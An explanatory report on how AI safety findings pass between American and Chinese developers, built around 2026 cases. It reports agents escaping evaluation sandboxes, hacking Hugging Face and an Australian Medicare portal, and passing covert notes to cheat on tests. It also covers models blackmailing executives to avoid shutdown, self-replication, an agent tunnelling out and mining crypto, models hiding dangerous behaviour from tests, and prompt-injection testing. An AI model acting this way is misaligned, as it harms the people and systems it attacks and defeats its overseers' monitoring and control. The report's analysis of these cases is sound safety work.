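# Sharing AI Safety Findings Between American and Chinese Developers

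## What counts as a safety finding, and how could it cross between the two countries?

A safety finding is knowledge that bears on whether an AI system is dangerous. It may be a research result, a test result, an incident report, a security flaw or a remedy. Companies in the United States and China train the world's most powerful AI models by broadly similar methods, so a fault found in one company's model may well exist in another's. But these companies compete for customers, and their governments treat AI as a matter of national security, so each side hesitates to share its own results even though it would like to know what the other has found.

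Suppose a lab is halfway through training a new model when a researcher notices that it refuses a request for attack code if the request looks like part of a test, but writes the code if the request looks like ordinary work. The team repeats the experiment and gets the same result. The model has learned to hide a dangerous behaviour from the tests that should reveal it. If the lab is in San Francisco, who in Beijing or Hangzhou knows about this after a week, a month or a year? And if the lab is in Hangzhou, who in San Francisco knows?

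An alarming result is a safety finding that gives other developers reason to change what they train, test or release. A developer that heard about one within a week could check a model it was still training. If it heard a month later, it might already have released that model, and after a year it would probably have built a model as capable as the one that produced the result.

### Who the developers are

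A frontier developer is a company that trains models at or near the limit of current capability. The United States has few of them. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, describes the frontier as largely a contest among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, with xAI, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia also building their own models. In China, Gul counts dozens of companies with competitive models. A Stanford analysis, summarised in The Decoder's *China captured the global lead in open-weight AI development during 2025*, gives a more conservative count of at least a dozen institutions producing state-of-the-art models. By either count, a warning to Chinese developers would have to reach many more organisations than a warning to American ones, including some that few people would expect to build frontier models.

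| Chinese developer | Background | Model family | A 2026 release |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Side project of a hedge fund | DeepSeek | V4.1 Flash (September) |
| Alibaba | E-commerce and cloud computing | Qwen | Qwen3.8-Max (preview in July) |
| Moonshot AI | Beijing startup | Kimi | K3 (July), then K3.1 Pro |
| Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI | Spin-off from Tsinghua University | GLM | GLM-5.3 (August) |
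| Xiaomi | Smartphones and other electronics | MiMo | MiMo-V2.6-Pro |
| Meituan | Food delivery | LongCat | LongCat 2.0 (June) |

ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu and Huawei maintain model families too.

Estimates of how far Chinese developers trail American ones vary considerably by source. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) cites a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that the performance gap had shrunk to about 3 percent by the autumn, from 15 percent earlier in the year. Estimates in months are less favorable to the Chinese developers. The research group Epoch AI found, in data running to early 2026, that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, and never by less than four. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's main technical contact with American AI developers, runs its own tests on Chinese models. Based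 on its April results, CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that model, released in June, roughly level with OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released the previous December.

These figures conflict less than they seem to. On GPQA Diamond, a public set of hard science questions, CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 91.4 percent and Anthropic's Mythos Preview at 92.9. On PortBench, a programming test that CAISI wrote and has kept private, the scores were 41.7 and 80.1. Strong models all do well on older exams, so an average weighted toward those exams shows almost no gap, while newer and harder tests show a wide one. Rankings also change quickly. Kimi K3 ranked third in the world on one index shortly after its July release and ninth by mid-September, according to ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026). The 2026 tests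 suggest a lag of four to eight months, though most of them predate the autumn's Chinese releases, so the lag may now be smaller. Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University, quoted in China Daily, puts it at two or three months.

American and Chinese developers also differ in what they release. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters (the numbers that encode what it has learned) anyone can download, run and test. The leading American developers mostly keep theirs private, though *Latest open artifacts (#25)* (Brand and Lambert, 2026) lists recent open models from Nvidia and the American startup Reflection. Leading Chinese developers commonly release their weights. *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (People's Daily, 2026) reports that Moonshot has released the full weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the world's largest open model by parameter count, and gives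 an official figure of more than 10 billion downloads for Chinese open models. The weights may come out shortly after the product. For example, Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on July 16 and planned to release its weights by July 27, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (UK AISI and CAISI, 2026).

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that on September 8, 2026, three US agencies accused six Chinese firms, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of doing this to American models in "malicious campaigns", and that China called the charge groundless. Analysts told Fortune that distillation was not the only explanation for the narrowing gap between American and Chinese models, according to *Faced with less compute and fewer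 tokens* (Osmonbekov, 2026). A distilled model may pick up some of the original model's faults along with its skills, and nobody will have told its developers what those faults are.

### Five kinds of finding

Published research is the least secret kind of finding, and it gives no single rival an advantage because every competitor can read it on the same day. But a paper may appear months after the experiment, and it usually describes a tendency of models in general, while a developer in a hurry would want to know about a fault in one model.

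Unpublished evaluation results are another kind of safety finding. A safety evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or is inclined to do, including dangerous abilities and resistance to misuse. To evaluate GLM-5.2, for example, CAISI downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and ran them on its own servers. CAISI gave the model 30 requests with a plainly malicious purpose, such as help with sabotage or with evading security software, and the model refused most of them. CAISI then gave it ten tasks that involved building a working attack on a software flaw step by step, without the openly malicious wording, and the model never refused. Z.ai's published results for the model included nothing on safeguards, so it is unclear whether the company ran such tests and kept the results private.

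CAISI chose to publish, but many test results stay private, at least for a long time. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), CAISI's British counterpart, has evaluated more than 30 models since November 2023, and until its first public trends report it had shared its results mainly with governments and AI companies. Such results are most urgent before a release, while the developer can still hold the model back. They also show competitors a model's strengths and weaknesses. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) points out that tests of whether a model can help with biological or nuclear weapons draw on sensitive national security information.

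An AI incident is a discrete event in which an AI system malfunctions, acts unexpectedly or is misused, causing or threatening serious harm. In July 2026, for example, a swarm of 700 OpenAI agents acting autonomously hacked Hugging Face. Incident reports are urgent within hours or days, because the same thing may be about to happen elsewhere. A competitor can seldom learn from them how to build a better model, though they can embarrass the company involved and expose weak points in its systems or its customers'. News of an incident tends to get out when it harms an outside company, but may not when a model misbehaves inside its developer's own network. Bucknall and colleagues note that the existing public databases of AI incidents rely on news articles, and that data on non-public incidents may be crucial for estimating risk.

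A security flaw is a weakness that lets someone steal a model, take control of it or get around its safeguards. In one test, CAISI puts an attacker's instructions in an email, calendar entry or document that an AI agent reads while working, and checks whether the agent obeys them. CAISI tries publicly known attacks and also uses an automated system to search for new ones suited to each model. A new attack calls for more secrecy than any other finding here, at least until a fix exists, because its description can be used to carry it out. If the sender's own model has the same flaw, a rival who receives the warning learns how to attack that model. The problem lasts longer with open weights because developers cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded. UK AISI describes the resulting risk of misuse as persistent and irreversible when the model has dangerous capabilities.

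The findings other developers would most like to have are remedies, such as a training method that removes the bad behaviour, a filter that blocks it or a monitor that catches it. Remedies are also the most commercially useful findings. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers and improves its performance along with its safety. A remedy can also reveal the flaw it repairs, and readers can study a published fix to work out an attack. In ExploitBench, one of the tests CAISI used, a model receives a vulnerable version of Chrome's JavaScript engine and the patch that fixes it, and has to produce an attack. GLM-5.2 achieved about 21 percent of the possible steps towards a full attack, and Mythos Preview about 57 percent.

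A single discovery can take several of these forms in turn. The hidden behaviour in the supposition begins as an unpublished evaluation result. It becomes an incident if the model leaves the lab and does harm. With luck, the team finds a remedy after some weeks and perhaps writes a paper by the end of the year.

### Seven steps from discovery to action

For a finding in one country to change what a developer does in the other, seven things have to happen.

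1. Someone discovers it. In the supposition this is hard from the start, since the model behaves well whenever it appears to be under test.
2. Someone recognises it as serious. A researcher may put the odd result down to a badly written test, or a manager may file it among a hundred other bugs.
3. The lab discloses it, which means letting the knowledge leave the building in some form.
4. Someone transmits it to a person at the other developer. A notice on a web page that nobody there reads has got through disclosure and no further.
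5. The recipients understand it. They need to be able to read the language, and they need enough detail to look for the same behaviour in their own model.
6. They believe it. A company that hears from a competitor that its next model may be dangerous will wonder whether the competitor just wants it to slow down.
7. Someone with authority acts on it, by changing the training, adding a test or delaying a release.

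A failure at any of these seven steps stops the finding, so the overall chance of success can be low even when each step is likely to succeed. If a finding had a 90 percent chance of passing each step, given that it had passed the ones before, it would pass all seven about 48 percent of the time. At 80 percent per step, it would pass all seven about 21 percent of the time. Nobody has measured the real probabilities, but they surely differ a great deal from step to step, so improving the strong steps would do little while a weak one remained.

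The steps also take time, and the lag between the two countries sets a rough deadline. UK AISI found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro matched the hacking abilities that closed frontier models had four to seven months earlier. The institute treats that interval as time for people who defend computer systems to prepare, and the same reasoning applies to developers. If an American lab finds a dangerous behaviour that appears only above a certain level of capability, Chinese labs will reach that level some months later, and a warning that takes a year will arrive after they have trained a model that capable. A warning from a Chinese lab may be too late even before it is sent, because American labs may already be running more capable models, but they could still learn from it about something their own tests had missed.

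When a Chinese developer releases a model's weights, an American tester can download the model and look for faults without waiting for the developer to disclose them. Closed American models can't be downloaded, and even CAISI tested them through the companies' online services. Downloading also has limits, because the tester sees only the finished model, and what the developer saw during training may leave no obvious trace in it.

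### The possible routes

A finding that a lab lets out could reach the other country by any of five routes. The lab can publish a paper, technical report or blog post that developers there read. An industry body, such as the Frontier Model Forum in the United States or the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance in China, can circulate it among member companies and conceivably pass it to its counterpart. A government that learns of it from a company can notify the other government; Washington proposed a system for this kind of exchange in September 2026. Scientists can share it through joint papers, conferences and Track 2 dialogues, which are meetings of experts who do not officially represent their governments. And an engineer can tell a former classmate or an old colleague, such as one from Microsoft Research Asia, the American company's laboratory in China, whose first head, Kai-Fu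 Lee, later founded the Chinese developer 01.AI.

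## Would an alarming result at an American lab reach Chinese developers?

If the lab publishes the result, it will reach Chinese developers quickly. In the best-documented case, a detailed Chinese report appeared the same evening, California time. If the lab keeps the result private, Chinese developers will probably hear nothing until the model harms an outsider who speaks up. OpenAI once took nearly three months to tell such an outsider. How Chinese developers respond to the news is much harder to trace.

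### The Hugging Face intrusion

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, and public dates make it possible to trace the news from inside the company to the Chinese press. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal team noticed in late May that an agent was using an improvised message board and reaching the internet when it shouldn't have been able to. The leaders who handled a related outage on July 5 did not understand this. By July 11, agents were running commands on Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI's own alarm went off on July 19, and the company connected the activity to the intrusion a day later. OpenAI could hardly have warned anyone in China in June, because the people who would have sent the warning did not yet understand the problem.

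Hugging Face, the victim, was the first to disclose the attack publicly. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, described an attack that an autonomous agent system had run from start to finish. Hugging Face did not know which model the system used. It might have been a hosted model with its safeguards bypassed, or an open-weight one. Many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, so for five days a Chinese developer could not rule out that the attacker was using its model. The post also advised users to replace their access tokens, which was useful for the Chinese companies that distribute their weights through the site.

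On July 21, OpenAI (2026) took responsibility. It identified the models as GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, both of which had been running with reduced safeguards in a test of hacking ability. The Chinese business outlet Yicai published *模型自主发动攻击，OpenAI遭遇史上首次评测失控事故* (roughly, "Model attacks on its own: OpenAI suffers history's first runaway evaluation"; 吕, 2026) at 11:53 a.m. on July 22 in Beijing, which was 8:53 p.m. on July 21 in San Francisco. The article covered both companies' accounts in detail and included comments from the chief scientist of 360 Group, a large Chinese security company.

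OpenAI released the rest in stages. On July 28 it named the third-party software whose unknown flaw had let the agents out, and said the agents had also got into accounts on four other services. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, compared that update with the victim's much fuller account. On August 5 two OpenAI employees told a security conference in Las Vegas that the trouble went back to early May, Fortune (2026) reported. The full technical report came out on August 26, alongside a separate investigation by METR and Redwood Research, which both study risks from AI.

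Only the August account gave details that another developer could use. OpenAI explained that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and that these made up 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board. The agents looked for answers elsewhere when they were stuck on problems that may have been impossible. Unauthorised communication between agents had been rising during training. OpenAI has monitors that read a model's written reasoning, and they would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach if it had run them on these tests. OpenAI later found that running the model with ChatGPT's ordinary instructions and surrounding software could reduce its tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold.

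Any lab that trains agents can check for impossible tasks in its test sets, internal tests that nobody monitors, and agents leaving each other notes. The July 21 statement had included only two parts of this explanation, the reduced safeguards and a promise of better monitoring. News of the result reached China within hours, but the full explanation took another five weeks, arriving about three months after the first sign of the problem inside OpenAI. If Chinese developers trail by four to eight months, they still had some time to use the explanation before their own models became as capable.

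Much of the Chinese coverage, however, was about a Chinese model's role in the response. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack logs with commercial models, the providers' safeguards blocked the requests, so it ran Z.ai's GLM-5.2 on its own servers instead. 龙, in *震惊硅谷！OpenAI模型“失控越狱”，入侵HuggingFace“抄答案”，智谱GLM 5.2临危救场*, put the Chinese rescue in the headline and repeated a joke that anyone OpenAI attacks has to use a Chinese model, because Claude won't help. In the state-run Global Times, Chen, Tao and Chen (2026), in *Chinese open-source model helps US system rein in rogue agent*, quoted an analyst who blamed America's closed approach to AI, but also a Fudan University researcher who wanted the two countries to work together on risk monitoring.

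The official Science and Technology Daily published advice closer to what a developer would need. In *热点回应丨OpenAI模型失控，中国开源模型“救场”*, 崔 (2026) interviewed Huang Wenhong of the CCID research institute, who recommended monitoring everything an agent does, isolating it automatically when it misbehaves, and treating every agent as a potential insider threat. A month later, OpenAI announced some of the same measures.

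Liu Zhiyuan, a computer scientist at Tsinghua University, was less worried. He told the magazine China Newsweek (中国新闻周刊) that, judging from OpenAI's case, people overestimate the risk of AI escaping control. The magazine published his remarks in *巨头慌了* (2026) on July 26, when OpenAI had released only its short first statement. He may have thought differently after reading the August report, which described agents organising themselves into what some of them called a swarm.

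### The Medicare portal

The second case moved far more slowly. On June 19, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal at Services Australia, the agency that runs the country's Medicare health system, and retrieved non-public files. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament to reconstruct what happened next.

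| Event (2026) | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Agents get in | July 11 | June 19 |
| OpenAI identifies the incident | July 20 | By August 12 |
| OpenAI tells the victim | By July 21 | September 10 |
| First public disclosure | July 16, by Hugging Face | September 23, by Australia's prime minister |
| OpenAI publishes an account | July 21, in full August 26 | September 28 |
| Chinese press report | July 22 | September 29, possibly earlier |

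OpenAI found the Medicare breach only when it went back over what it called "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". Its security team had recorded the incident by August 12. Two weeks later the company published its long report on Hugging Face, and two weeks after that it emailed Services Australia, at an address meant for security tips from the public. In the email, OpenAI described a vulnerability, reported no sign that the model had read patient records, and offered a briefing. Nobody at the agency noticed the email until the following afternoon. The prime minister's office heard about the breach nine days after the email arrived.

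Anthony Albanese, Australia's prime minister, disclosed the breach at the United Nations on September 23, 96 days after it happened. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that he criticised OpenAI's response. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised, agreed that it should have responded better, and acknowledged that its models had accessed more than one government website without authorisation.

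Xinhua, China's state news agency, covered the apology the next day. Its report, *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026), mentioned that the breach occurred during the training of an internal model that lacked the safeguards OpenAI applies to its public products. A developer in Hangzhou could learn from this the useful fact that such accidents happen during training as well as in tests of hacking ability, but little more.

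The delay matters more here than the coverage. OpenAI sent an email 83 days after the breach and at least 29 days after recording it, even though the victim was the government of Australia, a close American ally. OpenAI would be unlikely to tell a Chinese competitor any sooner about a fault that had harmed nobody in China. American law may also limit what it could say in private.

### Mythos

Anthropic acted differently with Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. It announced the danger and held back the model. In April 2026 it published a system card, a long document of test results, but at first only the American and British governments and about 50 American companies could use the model. According to *Australia gains access to powerful AI amid questions about readiness* (2026), a summary by Australian member of parliament Kate Chaney, Anthropic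 had extended access to about 150 more organisations in 15 countries by early June.

China was not among the beneficiaries, but people who write for Chinese readers studied the system card. Guan Aonan, an information security researcher, told 吕 in July that the card had already shown how an agent in a closed test environment could build a way out just because that helped it finish the task. The warning had been public for three months when roughly the same thing happened at OpenAI, which had the same document and still failed to contain its agent. To avoid a similar failure, Chinese developers would have had to make better use of the warning than OpenAI did.

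ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos*, a roundup of Chinese reactions, includes a commentary that called the limited release "a high-stakes bet" on Anthropic's doctrine of responsible AI, but did not say whether the bet was right. Founder Park, a Chinese publication for entrepreneurs, focused more on business and was pessimistic about the prospects of open labs with weaker models.

By August, the reaction among officials had hardened. According to a Bloomberg report cited by The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, Chinese officials thought models like Mythos could serve as offensive weapons, asked why Anthropic had denied China ordinary access, and were considering a list of countermeasures. These officials knew about the finding but took it as news about American power. Someone who reads it that way will want access or a way to retaliate, and may never ask whether a Chinese lab should test its own next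 model for the same ability.

Other people in China seem to have drawn a more useful lesson. In *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, written after the May summit in Beijing, Karson and Koh report that Mythos was a significant concern for their Chinese counterparts who think about AI risk, and that President Xi had recently singled out "technological loss of control" as a worry. Karson and Koh work on US-China relations at a think tank and were arguing for a notification channel, so they had some interest in finding shared concern, but they had direct contact with the people they describe.

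It is hard to connect any regulation to Mythos. On July 13 an institute under China's industry ministry invited companies to help build a safety benchmark for AI models, saying that existing frameworks were inadequate. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) lists the benchmark's six dimensions: content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy protection and trustworthiness. Mythos may have added urgency, but only the timing suggests this, and none of the six dimensions explicitly covers hacking ability or escape from a test environment.

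The clearest sign of a response from Chinese companies would be one of them withholding a model because it was too good at hacking. Moonshot instead planned to release Kimi K3's weights within two weeks of launching the model in July. This is only weak evidence that Moonshot ignored the warning, because it may have judged K3 to be far less capable than Mythos.

### A published experiment

An experiment should be easier to act on than news of an accident, because other labs can repeat it. In June 2025 Anthropic published a study of "agentic misalignment", its term for a model deliberately harming the organisation it works for as an agent. The researchers gave 16 models from several developers the job of handling email at a fictional company. Each model could learn from the emails that an executive was having an affair and was about to shut the model down. Many of the models threatened to expose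 the affair. Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4 did so in 96 percent of runs, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 percent. Anthropic put the code online.

Anthropic had already tested whether DeepSeek's model shared the fault found in another developer's model. DeepSeek could also download the code and run the same scenario on its next model. Chinese academics could do the same, and a paper from them would show that the result had reached Chinese researchers, but not that DeepSeek had changed its training. DeepSeek could also have changed its training without telling anyone, so a lack of Chinese papers would not show that it had made no change.

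### What publication leaves out

A company decides which of its results to publish, and the ones it leaves out can change what readers would conclude. METR's October 2026 review of Anthropic's risk report is unusually direct evidence of this. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. METR's best guess was still that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. A Chinese developer with only the public report would therefore have thought too highly of Anthropic's monitoring, and might have copied it with more confidence than it deserved.

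The published examples can also be invented. To show how its agents passed messages, OpenAI printed a made-up web address, which it described as highly representative of what it had seen. There may be good security reasons for this, but a lab that wants to train a monitor to spot such messages needs many real ones.

The models stay private too. OpenAI has deactivated and encrypted the internal model that led the attack on Hugging Face, which is sensible but prevents Chinese researchers from studying how its behaviour developed. The same problem applies to tests. After the incident, OpenAI built a new test to measure how readily a model compromises infrastructure, and reported the hundredfold drop mentioned above. A Chinese lab would need that test to find out whether its own product settings help as much.

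Near misses are probably the largest gap in disclosure. The message board had been active for two months before OpenAI disclosed anything, and the company's internal security incident of July 5 might never have become public if the agents had stayed inside OpenAI's network. On July 28, OpenAI briefly mentioned that its models had also got into "a few accounts" during other evaluations. It planned to tell the services' owners, but gave other developers no more detail.

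Fixes for ordinary software flaws reach Chinese developers more easily. OpenAI's agents exploited weaknesses in Artifactory, a commercial tool for managing software packages, and OpenAI reported them to the company that makes it. A Chinese lab that runs the tool can presumably install the repaired version like any other customer, without OpenAI having to contact anyone in China. But the patch fixes only the weaknesses these agents used, and doesn't stop a model from looking for new ones.

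### From reading to changing something

There is good evidence that people in China read and understood the American findings, but no evidence that a developer there changed anything in response. The July articles by 吕, 崔, and Chen and colleagues quote people from security companies and research institutes on what the Hugging Face incident means. None of the three articles describes a Chinese model developer inspecting its own test environments, adding monitors or delaying a release.

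Some developers may still have made such changes, since most would happen inside a company, where reporters can't see them. OpenAI's response is public because the company described it under considerable pressure. It paused part of its training, kept its largest planned run on hold, and began to require monitoring of written reasoning whenever a model at the level of GPT-5.6 Sol or above uses tools in training or evaluation. A Chinese lab that read the August report and switched on its own monitors would have had no similar pressure to announce it. It might prefer not to, since an announcement would invite questions about its earlier practices.

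Outsiders could look for a few signs that a result had reached Chinese developers. A technical report for a new Qwen, Kimi or GLM model could describe how the developer monitors internal tests, or cite the Hugging Face incident as its reason for doing so. A developer could postpone a release and explain why. Outside testers could run the 2025 blackmail scenario on successive DeepSeek models, though a falling blackmail rate might only mean that newer models had learned to recognise a well-known test.

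## Would an alarming result at a Chinese lab reach American developers?

Chinese developers publish few safety results, so an American developer is more likely to learn of a fault in a Chinese model from an outside tester than from the company that built it. Chinese researchers have still reported some alarming results in English. Foreign readers noticed one of these within a day but took nine weeks to notice another.

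SemiAnalysis, a California research firm, reviewed 857 models that nine Chinese companies released between 2021 and September 15, 2026. The companies were Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax and StepFun. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) reports that the researchers found a published safety result they could match to a specific model for 31 releases. Only nine of those results were available at or before launch. They found no safety disclosure at all for 813 releases.

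The count averages about 95 models per company, so it must include many minor versions that few developers anywhere would test separately. The share for flagship models may be considerably higher. Even so, Chinese companies published safety results before a launch only nine times in more than five years.

SemiAnalysis noted that the companies could have tested their models in private without publishing the results. Other results are reported without the model's name. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state research academy, evaluated 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai in July 2025, and rated nine of them medium risk and only four lower. *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, from ChinAI, a newsletter that translates Chinese writing on AI, notes that the academy's tests have identified high risks but that most of the reported results are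 anonymous. An American developer could learn that some Chinese model had a serious problem, but not which one.

Nobody appears to have counted American releases in the same way, so it is hard to say how unusual 3.6 percent is. The nearest comparison is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), in which a review panel graded companies on their safety practices. Its risk assessment grade combines six indicators, so it is only a rough guide to how much a company publishes.

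| Company | Country | Overall grade | Risk assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | US | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | US | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | US | C | C+ |
| Meta | US | D+ | D+ |
| xAI | US | F | D- |
| Z.ai | China | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | D- | F |
| DeepSeek | China | F | F |

The three leading American companies are well ahead of the Chinese ones on risk assessment, but xAI is only slightly ahead. American results can also arrive late. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), which covers both misuse and loss of control, is dated about six weeks after the model's launch. SemiAnalysis would not have counted the card as available at launch.

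### The Fudan self-replication study

In December 2024, four computer scientists at Fudan University in Shanghai reported that two open-weight models could make working copies of themselves without human help (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2024, *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*). OpenAI and Google had tested their own flagship models for this ability and reported the lowest level of risk.

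The researchers connected each model to software that let it type commands on a Linux computer, read the output and plan its next steps. They told it to replicate itself "as a running instance on the local device" and did not intervene after that. A trial counted as a success if the copy worked like the original, ran separately from it and stayed running. In ten trials each, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B succeeded nine times and Meta's Llama 3.1 70B five times. Neither model refused. In three trials Llama failed to find a way to replicate itself, and in some of its failures it started a dummy server in place of the copy's language model.

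This result is much less alarming than the paper's title, because the researchers asked for the replication and started each model in a folder that already held its own weights and code, on a machine able to run it. The model mainly had to copy the folder, start a server and check that the copy answered. A model escaping from a company would also need to get its weights out of a guarded network, find computers to run on and avoid being noticed, and the researchers tested none of that. In another experiment, a model copied itself to avoid being shut down, but only because the researchers had added code instructing it to replicate when a shutdown signal arrived.

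The disagreement with OpenAI and Google may also have come partly from the software around the models. Pan and colleagues mostly followed the companies' method, but made their models plan three steps ahead and write out what they still lacked. If such a small change can make a model succeed where it had failed, the American companies may have underestimated their own models. That would be worth knowing even to someone who dislikes the paper's talk of an "AI species".

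This finding was well placed to reach American developers because it was public and in English, and it contradicted two of them by name. It is unknown when they first read it. In March 2025, a follow-up from the same university, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025), reported that 11 of 32 systems could replicate. It also noted that OpenAI had assessed o3-mini, a newer model, on replication-related tasks and again found minimal risk. OpenAI may have missed the Fudan work, or may have read it and reasonably decided that copying a folder on request was too easy a test.

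Fudan also had less reason than a company to keep quiet, since it was not selling either model. Because Fudan had downloaded Qwen, its finding about the model did not depend on Alibaba disclosing anything.

### The ROME agent

A team linked to Alibaba reported a more worrying event far less prominently. *Let It Flow*, posted on December 31, 2025, is mostly about software for training AI agents and about ROME, an open-weight agent trained with it. The abstract does not mention the event. The account begins on page 15, in a subsection on how the team put together its safety data.

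Early one morning, Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations from the team's training servers, including attempts to probe the internal network and traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining. The team first suspected a configuration error or an outside intruder, but the violations recurred across several training runs. When the team compared the firewall's timestamps with its own logs, it found that the suspicious traffic coincided with episodes in which an agent was using tools and running code. In one case the agent had opened a reverse SSH tunnel, a connection from inside the network to an outside computer that can let someone outside bypass the firewall. It had also diverted processors from training to mining. According to the team, neither action was part of any assigned task.

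The team then sorted the incidents into categories, wrote new tasks with security traps hidden in them, and trained the model on examples of safe behaviour. Another developer could use most of this, along with the observation that the warning had come from the firewall and not from the training curves.

Hardly anyone seems to have noticed the passage for nine weeks. The team revised the paper in January, according to The Block's *Alibaba-linked AI agent hijacked GPUs for unauthorized crypto mining, researchers say* (2026), but the revision drew no attention either. On March 6 Alexander Long, a machine-learning researcher, posted a screenshot of the passage on X, where it drew 1.7 million views. Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026) followed the next day, 66 days after the paper appeared. The paper was in English, so language can't explain the delay.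 In the discussion under *The first confirmed instance of an LLM going rogue*, a post on the forum LessWrong, one commenter suggested that the incident was overlooked because it was an anecdote in the safety section of a paper about capabilities, and most readers skim such sections because most are boilerplate.

Once people abroad noticed the incident, they mainly argued about whether it had happened as described. sfv wondered in *sfv's Shortform* whether the agent had tried to escape. Someone replied that a malicious software package was more likely, since the tunnel would be very useful to an outside attacker but almost useless to an agent already inside Alibaba Cloud. Another LessWrong reader pointed out that the team described the incident under data collection, before the section on training. It might therefore have been caused by a different model that was producing examples for ROME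 to learn from.

According to a later post on X, which a commenter attributed to Alibaba, a model had simulated a cryptocurrency miner while investigating abnormal processor use for a security audit, and everything had stayed inside a strictly isolated sandbox. This is hard to reconcile with the paper, in which the behaviour went outside the intended sandbox, recurred over multiple runs and included a connection to an external address. Outsiders would need the logs to tell whether the paper overstated the event or the post played it down.

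The incident did enter one official database, the OECD's automated monitor of AI incidents. The entry, *Alibaba AI Agent ROME Engages in Unauthorized Crypto Mining and Network Tunneling* (2026), is dated March 7. Its explanation of why the case qualified begins with a wrongful-death lawsuit over a chatbot, apparently because the monitor drew on a news article that covered both. Someone searching the database would find the case, but would need the original paper to learn anything technical.

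There is no public sign that an American developer changed its training because of ROME. OpenAI had reason to be interested, since one of its teams noticed an agent reaching the internet in late May 2026. By then, the ROME paper had been public for almost five months and famous for nearly three. OpenAI may have known about the case and trusted the isolation of its own systems, much as Chinese developers may have read about Mythos and carried on.

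### MiniMax and M4

MiniMax, a Shanghai developer that listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026, gave its findings more publicity. On November 20, it published a post in English about an internal research model, MIM, that had broken a series of encryption schemes. MiniMax tested MIM on CryptanalysisBench, a test by researchers from ETH Zurich, Anthropic and elsewhere, whose harder tier includes 135 publicly reviewed schemes with no known practical attack. One of them, LOCKER, was a candidate for protecting data against quantum computers. MIM reduced the main calculation from 42 petabytes to 58 megabytes and recovered the shared secret in two seconds.

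MiniMax's post showed that a Chinese company had a model capable of finding new mathematical attacks. The schemes it described in most detail were candidates that the US standards agency, NIST, had never adopted, so the post did not mean that banks were suddenly exposed. MiniMax presented the work as a research success and called codebreaking a "clean testbed" for long reasoning. But because the test is public, American developers can run their own models on it and compare the results, which the ROME paper did not allow them to do.

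MiniMax released M4, its new flagship, on December 3. The launch post opens with the model's size, benchmark scores and speed on Chinese chips. On launch night, the Chinese technology site ifanr tried the model on 3D scenes, slides and photo editing. Its article, *新王 MiniMax M4 突袭！3T，谁说国模掉队了？* (2026) (roughly, "New king MiniMax M4 makes a surprise attack"), mentions that the weights would follow some weeks later.

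MiniMax had also reported more alarming findings from M4's testing and training, which Ma (2026) summarised in the Global Times article *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters*. M4 had broken published encryption schemes and found many serious, previously unknown flaws in open-source software. It had also combined flaws to escape a sandbox, gain greater control of outside machines and attack MiniMax's own infrastructure. The company strengthened its internal defences as a result.

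MiniMax restricted some of these abilities in the public version and planned to offer them separately to a limited number of "compliant domestic research institutions". CoinLab's *MiniMax weakens M4 cyber skills, keeps cipher-cracking MIM internal* (2026) describes M4 and MIM as separate models, with MIM open only to vetted researchers. AIAIAI.FYI's *MiniMax restricts some M4 capabilities and delays weights release over encryption-breaking concerns* (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, instead attributes the codebreaking to "an M4 model", so MIM may be a version of M4.

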